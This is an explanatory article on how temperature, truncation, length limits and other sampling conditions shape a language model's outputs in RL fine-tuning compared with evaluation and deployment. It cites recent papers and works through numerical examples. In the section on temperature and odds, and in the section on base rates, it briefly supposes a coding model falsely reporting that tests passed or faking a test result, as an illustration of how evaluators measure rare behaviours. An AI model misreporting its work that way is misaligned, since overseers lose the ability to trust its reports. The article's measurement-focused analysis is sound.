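# Measuring How a Language Model Behaves Under Its Training Sampling Settings Before RL Fine-Tuning

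## What are sampling conditions, and where do they enter RL fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning usually comes late in the training of a large language model. The developer has the model write answers to a set of prompts, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The answers depend partly on chance and partly on the sampling conditions, which are the developer's choices about how strongly to favour the likeliest words, where to stop, what instructions to wrap around the prompt, and which software to run. People who test the model before this stage, or use it afterwards, often choose other sampling conditions, which produce a different distribution of answers from the same weights. A behaviour that an evaluator never saw may therefore be fairly common in the answers used for training, or one that was common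 in the evaluation may never appear in them.

### From scores to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and a few special symbols, such as one that marks the end of an answer. At each position, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real number, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

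The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so small changes per token compound. A 1,000-token answer has a probability of about 0.00004 if each token has probability 0.99, and about 0.37 if each has probability 0.999.

Temperature, written T, is the number by which the software divides the logits before the softmax:

p_T(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

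where z_i is the logit of token i. At T = 1 the formula returns the model's own distribution. Values below 1 sharpen it and values above 1 flatten it. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the top token, and the limit is greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable next token. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, point out that greedy choices are only locally optimal, because a very probable sequence can begin with a less probable token. Greedy output is therefore not necessarily the model's most probable answer.

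Truncation removes some tokens from the draw altogether. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p truncation, also known as nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Unlike top-k, top-p keeps more tokens when the distribution is flat and fewer when it is peaked. In both cases the software rescales the surviving probabilities to sum to 1, which raises each of them.

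*A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) treats temperature, top-k and top-p as transformations of one next-token distribution. An example vocabulary of three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, shows what each transformation does. The last column gives the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Its standard definition is −Σ p log p (*Locally Typical Sampling*, 2022).

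| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.20 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.64 |
| T = 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.47 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.84 |

Lowering the temperature makes token C rare, while truncation makes it impossible to sample. The settings also interact. At T = 1, a top-p threshold of 0.9 removes token C. At T = 2, tokens A and B together hold only 0.81 of the probability, so the same threshold keeps token C if the software applies the temperature first.

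Holtzman and colleagues truncated the distribution because untruncated sampling from GPT-2, a 2019 model, gave incoherent text. They blamed an unreliable tail of tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens. When they searched for the most probable text instead, they got endless repetition. Current models are far better than GPT-2, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the reasoning explains why a developer might cool or truncate the distribution when they want one good answer rather than varied answers to learn from.

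### The other sampling conditions

Temperature and truncation are the best-known sampling conditions, and the list is longer than that. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents a tool in TRL, an open-source library for this kind of training, and its configuration page is a convenient inventory. Besides temperature, top-k and top-p it has a minimum-probability cutoff, which scales with the probability of the top token, and a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. By default all of these leave the model's own distribution as it is. The remaining conditions are these:

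- The prompt template is the fixed pattern of markers, roles and system instructions around the user's words. A model fresh from pretraining simply continues plain text, whereas later training stages all rely on a template. Some templates also carry switches, for instance one that turns a model's visible reasoning on or off.
- The length limit is the largest number of tokens an answer may have. TRL's default is 256, which would cut most long reasoning short.
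- The stop rule says when an answer ends. Usually this is at the end-of-sequence token, but not always: Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of code that OpenAI wrote in 2019, found that the code went on sampling past that token until the answer reached a fixed length.
- Tools are functions, such as a calculator or a search engine, that the model can call in the middle of an answer. The results enter the text and change everything that follows.
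- The software that generates the text is often a fast inference engine such as vLLM, separate from the software that computes the training update.
- Numerical precision is the number of bits the computer uses for each number. Lower precision rounds the logits more coarsely.

Changing one of these conditions can change another. For example, when a developer turns on tools in TRL, the library replaces the prompt template of several known model families with a patched version. An evaluator who copies the temperature and the tools but keeps the original template is therefore not quite reproducing the training conditions.

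### One step of RL fine-tuning

In RL, the model is called a policy, which is a probability distribution π(y | x) over outputs y given a prompt x. The sampling policy is the distribution the training outputs are drawn from, which reflects temperature, truncation and numerical effects. The two are the same only if the sampling conditions don't change the model's probabilities.

A training step starts with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the software samples a group of rollouts (eight by default in TRL). A rollout is one output or, when the model uses tools, one full sequence of actions. Each rollout then receives a reward, which is a single number for the whole output.

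The rewards become advantages. An advantage expresses how much better a rollout did than some baseline, and in the group-based version the baseline is the average of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight rollouts solve a problem and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no direction for the update. Dividing by the standard deviation is optional, and some researchers argue that it weights questions differently depending on their difficulty.

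The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. It follows the average of A × ∇ log π(y | x), where A is the advantage and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in weight space that makes output y more probable. The average is over outputs that the policy itself sampled. Sampling conditions enter here because they determine which outputs appear in the average and how often.

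Many developers also add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, a frozen copy that is most often the instruction-tuned model from which RL started. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y sampled from π of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

The KL penalty is zero when the trained policy and the reference model agree everywhere, and it grows when the policy puts probability on outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. The developer multiplies it by a coefficient, β, and subtracts the result from the reward or adds it to the loss. Lambert (2026) observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty has become less common as training has shifted towards reasoning tasks. TRL now sets β to zero by default. When the penalty is used, it is computed from the same sampled rollouts as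 everything else in the step.

### Where the reward comes from

In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model. Developers train this second network on human judgements of which of several answers is better, so that it can score new answers. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program computes the reward by comparing the model's final answer with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests. One training pipeline can use both. According to Lambert, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 first went through a long phase of RL on checkable reasoning problems, and a later phase combined such problems with reward models for general preferences.

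Unusual outputs can be harder to notice when the reward comes from a reward model than when it comes from a program that looks for a final answer in a marked place. If the length limit cuts off the text before the answer, the program gives no credit, and the reason for the zero is easy to find. A reward model scores any text, even text very unlike its training data, and the score may look normal.

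Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of two algorithms that recur throughout the literature, trains an extra network to predict the eventual reward at each token, and computes advantages by comparing the actual reward with that prediction. It also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities to a narrow band around 1, to limit how far a single update moves the policy.

DeepSeekMath introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but doesn't need its value network, because it uses the average reward of a group of rollouts for the same prompt as the baseline. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, and the standard version adds the KL penalty directly to the loss.

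### Which distribution does a number describe?

By the end of a project, a team has usually collected many measurements of a model, such as benchmark scores, refusal rates, average rewards, entropy and KL divergence. Each measurement describes the model's outputs under particular sampling conditions, which may be those used in training, in evaluation, in deployment, or others.

A behaviour's base rate, the share of outputs that show it before training starts, depends on the sampling settings. If an evaluator runs 500 different prompts with greedy decoding and finds no case of a model faking a test result, that figure covers only one output per prompt. Training at T = 1 will draw thousands of other outputs, and some of them may contain the behaviour. Users at, say, T = 0.7 with top-p truncation would see yet another rate. Each rate is correct for its own settings, but only the one measured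 under the training settings shows how often the behaviour will appear in the outputs that the reward scores.

Sampling temperature also enters the training update. OpenAI's 2019 program divides the logits by the temperature when it generates answers, and again when it computes the log-probabilities of the finished answers. Without the second division, at any temperature other than 1, the update would treat the answers as draws from a distribution that did not generate them. When the Hugging Face team left this division out, the KL divergence rose faster than they expected and performance got worse. They describe the test as informal and give no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

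Four assumptions of RL fine-tuning depend on keeping these distributions apart.

1. Rollouts are on-policy, meaning that they come from the same distribution that the update formula assumes. Lambert notes that the derivations require this exactly, while practical systems only approximate it, since waiting for perfect synchrony slows training down and the sampling and training software can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. He also records a looser use of "on-policy", common in work on preference data, for any output of an earlier version of the same model. The assumption concerns the strict sense.

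2. The behaviours that matter get sampled. A reward can only strengthen or discourage directly what turns up in a rollout, so a valuable skill or a dangerous habit that the sampling conditions keep out of the group receives no reward of its own, good or bad.

3. The KL penalty measures the drift that the developer will deploy. In practice the software estimates it on the tokens that training generated. If users meet the model at another temperature or behind another template, the distance between the old and the new model under their conditions may be larger or smaller than the one in the training log.

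4. The reward model is reliable on what the policy samples. Lambert gives a case where it is not: if the length limit regularly cuts answers off, the reward model receives fragments unlike its training data and its scores become unpredictable. His remedy is to score only answers that reach the end-of-sequence token and to give the others a fixed penalty. OpenAI's 2019 code had a similar rule, with a reward of −1 for any continuation that lacked a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens.

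## Which settings do developers train, evaluate and deploy with?

The gap between training and evaluation settings varies widely between projects. OpenAI's first experiments with human feedback on language models used the same temperature for training and evaluation. NVIDIA trained a reasoning model at T = 1.2 and reported its scores at T = 0.6 with top-p truncation. DeepSeek lowered the temperature between two stages of one training pipeline. Length limits often differ by more than temperatures do, and some developers changed them partway through training.

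### OpenAI's 2019 experiments

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 on four tasks: continuing a story in a cheerful style, continuing it in a vividly descriptive style, summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles. They used T = 0.5 for the news articles and T = 0.7 for the other three tasks, and gave better sample quality as the reason. They did not truncate the distribution. A Hugging Face team that reproduced the code reports that top-k was off and top-p was 1.

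Ziegler and colleagues built the temperature into the model by dividing its logits by T before RL began, then sampled and trained at a nominal temperature of 1. An evaluator who loaded the original GPT-2 and sampled at T = 1 would therefore have seen a flatter distribution than the one RL started from. In the earlier three-token example, token C has a probability of 9.0% at T = 1 and 4.4% at T = 0.7.

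Evaluation used the same temperatures as training but handled endings differently. During RL, story continuations without a full stop in the required place received a fixed penalty. Before labellers saw any continuations, the software discarded such samples and cut the others at the full stop. Summaries had a similar rule, with a line break between the 55th and 75th tokens in place of the full stop. Labellers therefore judged only outputs that ended properly, so their preferences cannot show how often the policy failed to produce a proper ending.

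Hugging Face notes that OpenAI's later summarisation code does stop sampling at the end-of-text token. OpenAI's researchers compared several temperatures and top-p values for that project in 2020 and found that very low temperatures worked best for summaries. The test was too small to show whether top-p truncation worked better than moderate temperatures.

### Reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL on problems with checkable answers, with 16 outputs sampled per question at a temperature of 1. DeepSeek-R1 had a longer pipeline with two RL stages. The first stage also sampled 16 outputs per question at a temperature of 1, and the second lowered the temperature to 0.7.

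DeepSeek-AI says it lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in the second stage because higher temperatures led to incoherent text, but it gives no figures. Since the first stage, the model had also been through another round of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning and other material. The prompts were more diverse, and in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps they included general instructions, with responses scored by reward models. Any of these changes could have made incoherent text more likely at a temperature of 1, so the change to 0.7 is weak evidence about which temperature suits RL in general.

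A base rate for the second stage has to come from the checkpoint that entered that stage, sampled at T = 0.7. At T = 1, the same checkpoint would produce more incoherent answers than were among the answers scored during that stage, and an evaluator might mistake the extra ones for a problem that training was about to act on.

The NVIDIA model has a clearer split between training and evaluation settings. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. They sampled at T = 1.2 during training, but used T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with 16 samples per prompt, for the published scores. Validation during training used settings close to those of the final evaluation, apart from the length limit. The rewards in their training logs therefore come from sampling at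 T = 1.2, while the validation scores come from sampling at about 0.6.

Some researchers use T = 1 for both training and evaluation. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) did this with their main models in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, a study of on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model generates the rollouts and a larger "teacher" model provides feedback on every token.

The table sets the training conditions of these projects beside the conditions behind their reported scores.

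| Project | Temperature in training | Temperature in evaluation | Length limit in training (tokens) | Length limit in evaluation (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, stories | 0.7 | 0.7 | 24 | 24 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit posts | 0.7 | 0.7 | 75 | 75 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, news articles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 | 75 |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 1.2 | 0.6, with top-p 0.95 | about 8,000, then 16,000 | 32,000 |
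| Liu, Lou and colleagues | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9,000 in the main comparison | 39,000 for maths, 36,000 for code |

Deployment settings can differ from both the training and evaluation settings. NVIDIA released its model publicly, so people who run it on their own machines can choose any temperature. If they choose T = 1, their settings match neither the training rollouts nor the published evaluations.

### Length limits

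In the two recent projects in the table, the output limit in evaluation is about four times the limit during most or all of training. The training limit is lower partly because long rollouts take up most of the computing time in this kind of RL. Evaluation can therefore include answers longer than any that training rewarded.

In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) aimed to shorten a reasoning model's answers without making it less accurate. The model answers each training question several times, the software keeps the correct answers of no more than 3,500 tokens, and ordinary supervised training makes those answers more probable. The updated model then writes the next batch. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average answer across five mathematics benchmarks fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%.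 On AIME 2025, a hard benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 4,039 tokens per answer, which is longer than any answer that training had rewarded. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that what the model learns from short answers carries over to longer ones.

Training with a longer token limit does not always give better results. Liu, Lou and colleagues trained the same student with four limits and tested each version with up to 39,000 tokens. On AIME 2024, average accuracy over eight answers was 42.9% after training with a limit of 3,000 tokens, 45.8% with 9,000, 44.2% with 16,000 and 43.3% with 39,000. Their explanation is that the teacher becomes less confident as the student's text gets longer, so its feedback on late tokens contains less information. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference between the highest and lowest scores is slightly less than one problem,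 and the order of the four limits could easily change with another test set.

DeepSeek and NVIDIA raised the token limit during training. DeepSeek doubled DeepSeek-R1-Zero's limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of 10,400, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that both accuracy and answer length jumped at that point. NVIDIA doubled its limit only in the last of eight runs. The model adapted quickly, but its gains on hard mathematics were marginal and most of the improvement came in other subjects.

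### Why the values differ

Training needs variety among the answers to the same question. In GRPO, as explained earlier, a group in which every answer gets the same reward provides no direction for the update. Suppose that a model solves a certain problem 95% of the time at a low temperature and 80% of the time at a higher one. With 16 independent answers per question, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

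1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

where p is the success rate. This comes to 56% at the low temperature and 97% at the high one. The less reliable setting gives the trainer a usable group almost every time, whereas a user who will read only one answer should prefer the other.

The figures in this example are invented, but developers have faced this problem. NVIDIA's training software discarded prompts on which the model always succeeded or always failed, and the team chose a temperature of 1.2 to start training with more varied outputs. They found that a high temperature only delays the loss of variety, because entropy still declines steadily during training, so they also kept a small KL penalty and loosened the clipping to let improbable tokens gain probability faster.

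A wrong answer in a training batch does little harm and may even help, because the update pushes the model away from it. But outputs that are mostly nonsense take up computing time and, if a reward model is used, may fall outside the range of text it can score reliably. The temperatures OpenAI used in 2019 (0.7 and 0.5) and DeepSeek used in its second stage (0.7) both favor quality over variety. Both developers were also using reward models, although with so few cases this may be a coincidence.

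Evaluators also fix their own settings to compare models fairly. The NVIDIA team ran every open model they compared under their own evaluation conditions, and they warn that the scores may differ from those the original developers published. Using the same conditions makes the models comparable, but it does not bring the evaluation closer to the conditions under which each model was trained.

### Experiments on the training temperature

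Three groups varied the rollout temperature to see how it affected training. All three used small models, with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, that could already reason step by step, and measured the results on mathematics.

NVIDIA's team compared training temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2 at two points, in the first of its eight training runs and again in the seventh, when the model was already strong. In the early test, training at 0.6 became unstable, and both the average reward and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell significantly. Training at 1.2 began with lower rewards, which rose steadily and overtook those at 0.6. In the late test, 1.2 again gave better rewards and more stable validation scores, even though one might expect a strong model to benefit from a low temperature that concentrates on what it already does well. *Scaling Up RL* presents these results as curves, without final scores in the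 text, and cautions that they may depend on the model.

Each reward curve shows rewards for outputs sampled at that run's own temperature, so the curves can differ at the start, before the two runs have learned anything different. The AIME scores are a better comparison because the team's validation checks used roughly the same sampling settings throughout. Those scores followed the same pattern.

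Zhao and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model with on-policy supervised fine-tuning, using rollouts sampled at temperatures of 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. At 0.3 and 0.6, the answers became far too short and accuracy dropped, sometimes to the point of collapse. At 1.2 and 1.5, the training loss kept rising and never converged. Training was stable only at 1.0. Their explanation is that any other temperature breaks the on-policy assumption. At low temperatures, for example, training the model on its own samples may sharpen its output distribution, and each further round would sharpen it again.

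The explanation is plausible but does not fully fit their set-up. They sampled with top-p 0.95, which also changes the distribution, yet training was stable. Small departures from the model's own distribution seem tolerable here, but the experiment does not show where the limit lies between T = 0.6 and T = 1, or between 1 and 1.2.

Distillation uses two temperatures, one for the student, which generates text, and one for the teacher, which scores it. Liu, Lou and colleagues got better results with both at 1.0 than with both at 0.8 or with the student at 1.0 and the teacher at 0.2.

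Setting the teacher to 0.2 gives a poor result because it trains the student towards a much sharper distribution than the one the student samples from. A token that is twice as probable as another under the teacher at T = 1 is 32 times as probable at T = 0.2. The result with both models at 0.8 is more informative, because two models that agree exactly at T = 0.8 also agree at T = 1, so the ideal end point of training is the same. The temperature still changes which texts the student writes during training and how strongly the feedback separates one token from another. Liu, Lou and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to less varied outputs and a weaker contrast between tokens.

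This is the least secure of the three results. The student was Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been through extensive RL, and the researchers describe distillation into it as highly unstable. Even their best runs improved at first and then gradually declined. The comparison is therefore between runs that all eventually deteriorated, and it uses only one benchmark. The researchers also had to patch their inference engine to return temperature-scaled logits for existing text, which suggests that a developer who only changes the sampling temperature in a configuration file may not get the same temperature in the scoring step.

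All three groups found that temperatures below 1 made training worse. NVIDIA trained successfully at 1.2, but Zhao and colleagues could not. Differences between their methods might explain this. NVIDIA's version of GRPO learns from failures as well as successes, clips large changes and penalises drift from a reference model, while on-policy supervised fine-tuning learns only from the answers it keeps and has no such penalty. Running one group's method at the other's temperature would help settle the question. For now, T = 1 is the best-supported starting point for small reasoning models trained on mathematics, but DeepSeek's second stage suggests that it may fail for larger models and broader tasks.

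### Temperatures that change during training

A short trial can favor the wrong temperature. In the early NVIDIA test, the run at 0.6 had higher rewards at first but later became unstable and had lower rewards, so a developer who chose between the two settings after a brief trial would have picked 0.6. The best temperature may also shift as the model changes. One traditional response in RL is annealing, which means starting with a high temperature and lowering it on a fixed schedule. However, NVIDIA's late-stage result is evidence against assuming that a lower temperature is always better towards the end of training.

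Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, let the training process choose. Their method, TAMPO, keeps a list of candidate temperatures and a probability for each. All candidates start out equally likely, and every training step then goes as follows:

1. The software draws one temperature from the list, samples a group of rollouts for each prompt at that temperature, and updates the language model with GRPO in the usual way.
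2. It takes the finished rollouts and computes how probable each would have been at every candidate temperature. This needs no new rollouts, since the temperature only rescales logits.
3. For each rollout, it turns these likelihoods into weights that add up to 1 across the candidates, then multiplies them by the rollout's advantage. A temperature gains credit if it would have made good rollouts likely and loses credit if it would have made bad ones likely.
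4. It averages the credit over the batch, blends the result into a running average, and converts the running averages into new probabilities for the next draw.

The second step relies on a given text being more probable at some temperatures than at others. Dang and colleagues prove that the likelihood of a rollout has a single peak as the temperature varies, because the log-probability of each token is a concave function of 1/T (a linear term minus a convex one) and a sum of concave functions is concave. The table illustrates this with the three-token example, assuming for simplicity that the logits are the same at each position. It gives the average log-probability per token for three short texts, where values closer to zero mean a more probable text.

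| Text | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | **−0.14** | −0.41 | −0.68 |
| A, A, B | −0.81 | **−0.74** | −0.85 |
| A, B, C | −2.14 | −1.41 | **−1.18** |

A text made only of the most likely choices fits the lowest temperature best, and one with several unlikely choices fits the highest. If A, B, C were the only correct answer of the three, the method would shift probability towards T = 2.

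Advantages within a GRPO group add up to zero, so a temperature earns credit only if it suits the good rollouts better than the bad ones. The last step of the calculation subtracts the lowest running average from every candidate's average, which gives the worst candidate a probability of exactly zero. The software won't sample at that temperature on the next training step, but the candidate can recover because its credit keeps changing with rollouts drawn at other temperatures.

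Dang and colleagues report that TAMPO did better than fixed temperatures and hand-designed schedules on five mathematical benchmarks. TAMPO makes it harder to measure behaviour before a run, because the training temperature is drawn from a distribution that changes from step to step. The probabilities at the first step are known in advance, so an evaluator can describe the start of the run by measuring a base rate at each candidate temperature and averaging the rates with equal weights. Describing later steps requires a log of the temperatures actually drawn and a checkpoint from the same point in training.

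## Why does the same model behave differently at another temperature?

Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights, so the network computes the same logits for a given text at every temperature. Temperature changes the probabilities that the sampler computes from those logits. The effect on the output then grows, because each sampled token becomes part of the network's next input.

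### Temperature acts on odds

In the softmax formula every token has the same denominator, so the denominator cancels when one token's probability is divided by another's:

p_T(i) / p_T(j) = exp((z_i − z_j) / T) = (p_1(i) / p_1(j))^(1/T)

Here p_1 is the probability at T = 1. Sampling at temperature T therefore raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 it squares them, and at T = 2 it takes their square root.

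Suppose a coding model about to report on its work has only two possible continuations, and one is a false claim that the tests passed. At T = 1, the false claim has a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The odds fall to about 1 to 709 (a probability of 0.14%) at T = 0.7 and 1 to 9,801 (0.01%) at T = 0.5. In a batch of 8,192 rollouts (for example, 16 answers to each of 512 prompts), the expected number of false claims is about 82 at T = 1, 12 at T = 0.7 and 1 at T = 0.5. At T = 0.5, the batch has a 43% chance of containing none.

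The table applies the same rule to other starting probabilities in a two-way choice.

| Probability at T = 1 | At T = 1.2 | At T = 0.7 | At T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 58.4% | 64.1% | 69.2% |
| 90% | 86.2% | 95.8% | 98.8% |

With more than two options, the result also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. If a token has 40% at T = 1 and sixty others have 1% each, the first token rises to 96% at T = 0.5, even though it started with less than half the probability.

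A behaviour with several possible wordings can become less common at lower temperatures in the same way. For example, a model might decline a request 60% of the time at T = 1, with three equally likely opening words, and comply 40% of the time, always with the same opening word. It would decline in 53% of answers at T = 0.7, in 43% at T = 0.5, and never under greedy decoding, because the most probable first token belongs to compliance. The overall rate at T = 1 is therefore not enough to predict the rate at another temperature.

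### Small changes compound over a long answer

Suppose each token has a 1% chance of being a slip, meaning a token that spoils the answer. A 1,000-token answer, as in the earlier example, then has a probability of about 0.00004 of containing no slips. If the model chooses between two options at each token, lowering the temperature to T = 0.7 cuts the chance of a slip about sevenfold, to 0.14%, and raises the probability of a slip-free answer more than 5,000-fold, to about 24%.

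| Temperature | Chance of a slip per token | Clean 1,000-token answers | Length at which half the answers are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.1% | fewer than one in a billion | 32 tokens |
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% | 69 tokens |
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 24% | about 490 tokens |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 90% | about 6,800 tokens |

The last column uses a formula for tasks with many steps that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If each step succeeds with probability p, the task's success rate falls to s after ln(s) / ln(p) steps. The formula assumes that slips are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the model never recovers from one. Sinha and colleagues offer it only as an aid to intuition, and their experiment contradicts it.

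The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. They then edited the chat history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The higher that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason before they answer.

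Sinha and colleagues also report that temperature did not alter the decline over successive turns. This is likely because lowering the temperature reduces errors only where the right token is already the most probable one, and makes errors more frequent where a wrong token is the most probable.

Models can also recover from errors in their reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested this by inserting errors into models' reasoning and letting them continue. Every model tested, from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, sometimes corrected the error within the same answer. Success rates still dropped by an average of 78.1% for models under 30 billion parameters and by 41.7% for larger ones, excluding DeepSeek-R1.

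A separate objection to assuming a constant slip rate is that a few key tokens may decide whether an answer is right, as *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues. The paper cites a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If only 90 tokens in 1,000 can slip, each with a 1% chance at T = 1, the share of clean answers is 40% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.7. The effect of temperature is still large but far smaller than 5,000-fold, so the table above is best read as an extreme case. By its own account, the paper's argument is a synthesis of other people's results, and nobody has yet measured its quantities together on one benchmark.

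### Why hot samples become incoherent

Raising the temperature above 1 can have a much larger effect than a two-way choice suggests, because a sensible token competes with thousands of unsuitable ones. Suppose the top token has a probability of 99.99% and 10,000 others share the remaining 0.01% equally, so each has a probability of one in 100 million. At T = 2, the softmax in effect takes the square root of every probability and then rescales. The square root of one in 100 million is one in 10,000, so the 10,000 unlikely tokens together now weigh as much as the top token, and their combined share rises from 0.01% to 50%.

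More moderate temperatures also have an effect over a long answer. In the same example, the tail has 0.2% of the probability at T = 1.2 and 4.4% at T = 1.5. The chance that a 1,000-token answer contains no tail tokens is 90% at T = 1, 12% at T = 1.2 and practically zero at T = 1.5. Real tails are less even, so the temperature at which text becomes incoherent varies across models and kinds of text. This may partly explain why NVIDIA could train at 1.2 while DeepSeek found it needed to go below 1 for its second stage.

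Temperature also matters more at some positions than at others. In *Let It Calm*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct along its answers to a broad multiple-choice test and found that it declined on average from beginning to end. In another test, with a reasoning model, they started alternative continuations from different points in an answer and took a majority vote, which was more accurate when the continuations branched off early. Their information-theoretic argument that entropy has to decline does not hold for all text, because entropy rises if the first token is fixed and the second is a coin flip. The measurements are better evidence, though they cover few models.

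Based on these results, Yang and colleagues built an RL sampler that starts each answer at about T = 1.2 and lowers the temperature as the answer gets longer. The temperature falls no lower than 0.1 for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 0.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model, which tended to write plausible but wrong solutions at very low temperatures. An evaluator needs the full temperature schedule to reproduce the conditions of such a run, since no single temperature would give the same answers.

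### Cooling tokens and cooling whole answers

A low temperature favors the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable complete answer. Suppose a model's first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4, and that X can be followed by ten equally likely endings but Y by only one. Each complete answer that starts with X then has a probability of 0.06, compared with 0.4 for the one that starts with Y. Greedy decoding, the limit of low temperature, chooses X and ends with an answer less than a sixth as probable as the best one.

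Sharpening whole answers would mean raising each complete answer's probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling once over all answers, which gives the power distribution. At T = 0.5, this procedure and token-by-token temperature sampling shift the example's probabilities in opposite directions.

| | Answers starting with X | Answers starting with Y |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Each token cooled to T = 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
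| Whole answers cooled to T = 0.5 | 18% | 82% |
| Each token cooled towards T = 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Whole answers cooled towards T = 0 | 0% | 100% |

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that the two distributions differ in general. To weigh a possible next token, the power distribution raises the probability of each complete answer that begins with it to the power 1/T, then adds the results. Ordinary low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities first, then raises the sum to that power. At T = 0.5, squaring ten probabilities of 0.06 and then adding the results gives 0.036, whereas adding them and then squaring the sum gives 0.36. For Y, which has one ending, both orders give 0.16. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), constructs another two-token case in which the two methods favour different first tokens.

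*Power-SMC* (2026) points out that temperature sampling rescales at every token, while the power distribution rescales only once. In the example, squaring the probabilities of the ten endings after X reduces their combined weight to 0.1, and rescaling multiplies it by ten to bring it back to 1. Y has only one ending, so squaring and rescaling leave its weight at 1. Token-level cooling therefore gives more weight than the power distribution does to paths with uncertain later tokens, which is why X keeps its lead.

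Developers use token-level temperature because it is cheap. An exact calculation of the power distribution requires a sum over every possible answer, and Scheufele, Blohm and Garg (2026), in *Temperature Scaling in Discrete Sequence (Language) Models*, note that this is out of reach for any realistic vocabulary and length. They fine-tune a model to approximate the result instead. Karan and Du leave the model as it is and approximate the distribution by repeated revision:

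1. The program drafts a block of text in the ordinary way.
2. It picks a random position in the text so far and regenerates everything from there.
3. It compares how probable the old and new versions are under the power distribution, corrects for how easily the drafting step produces each one, and accepts or rejects the new version at random with a probability based on that comparison.
4. After several such revisions (ten in their cost estimate), it moves on to the next block.

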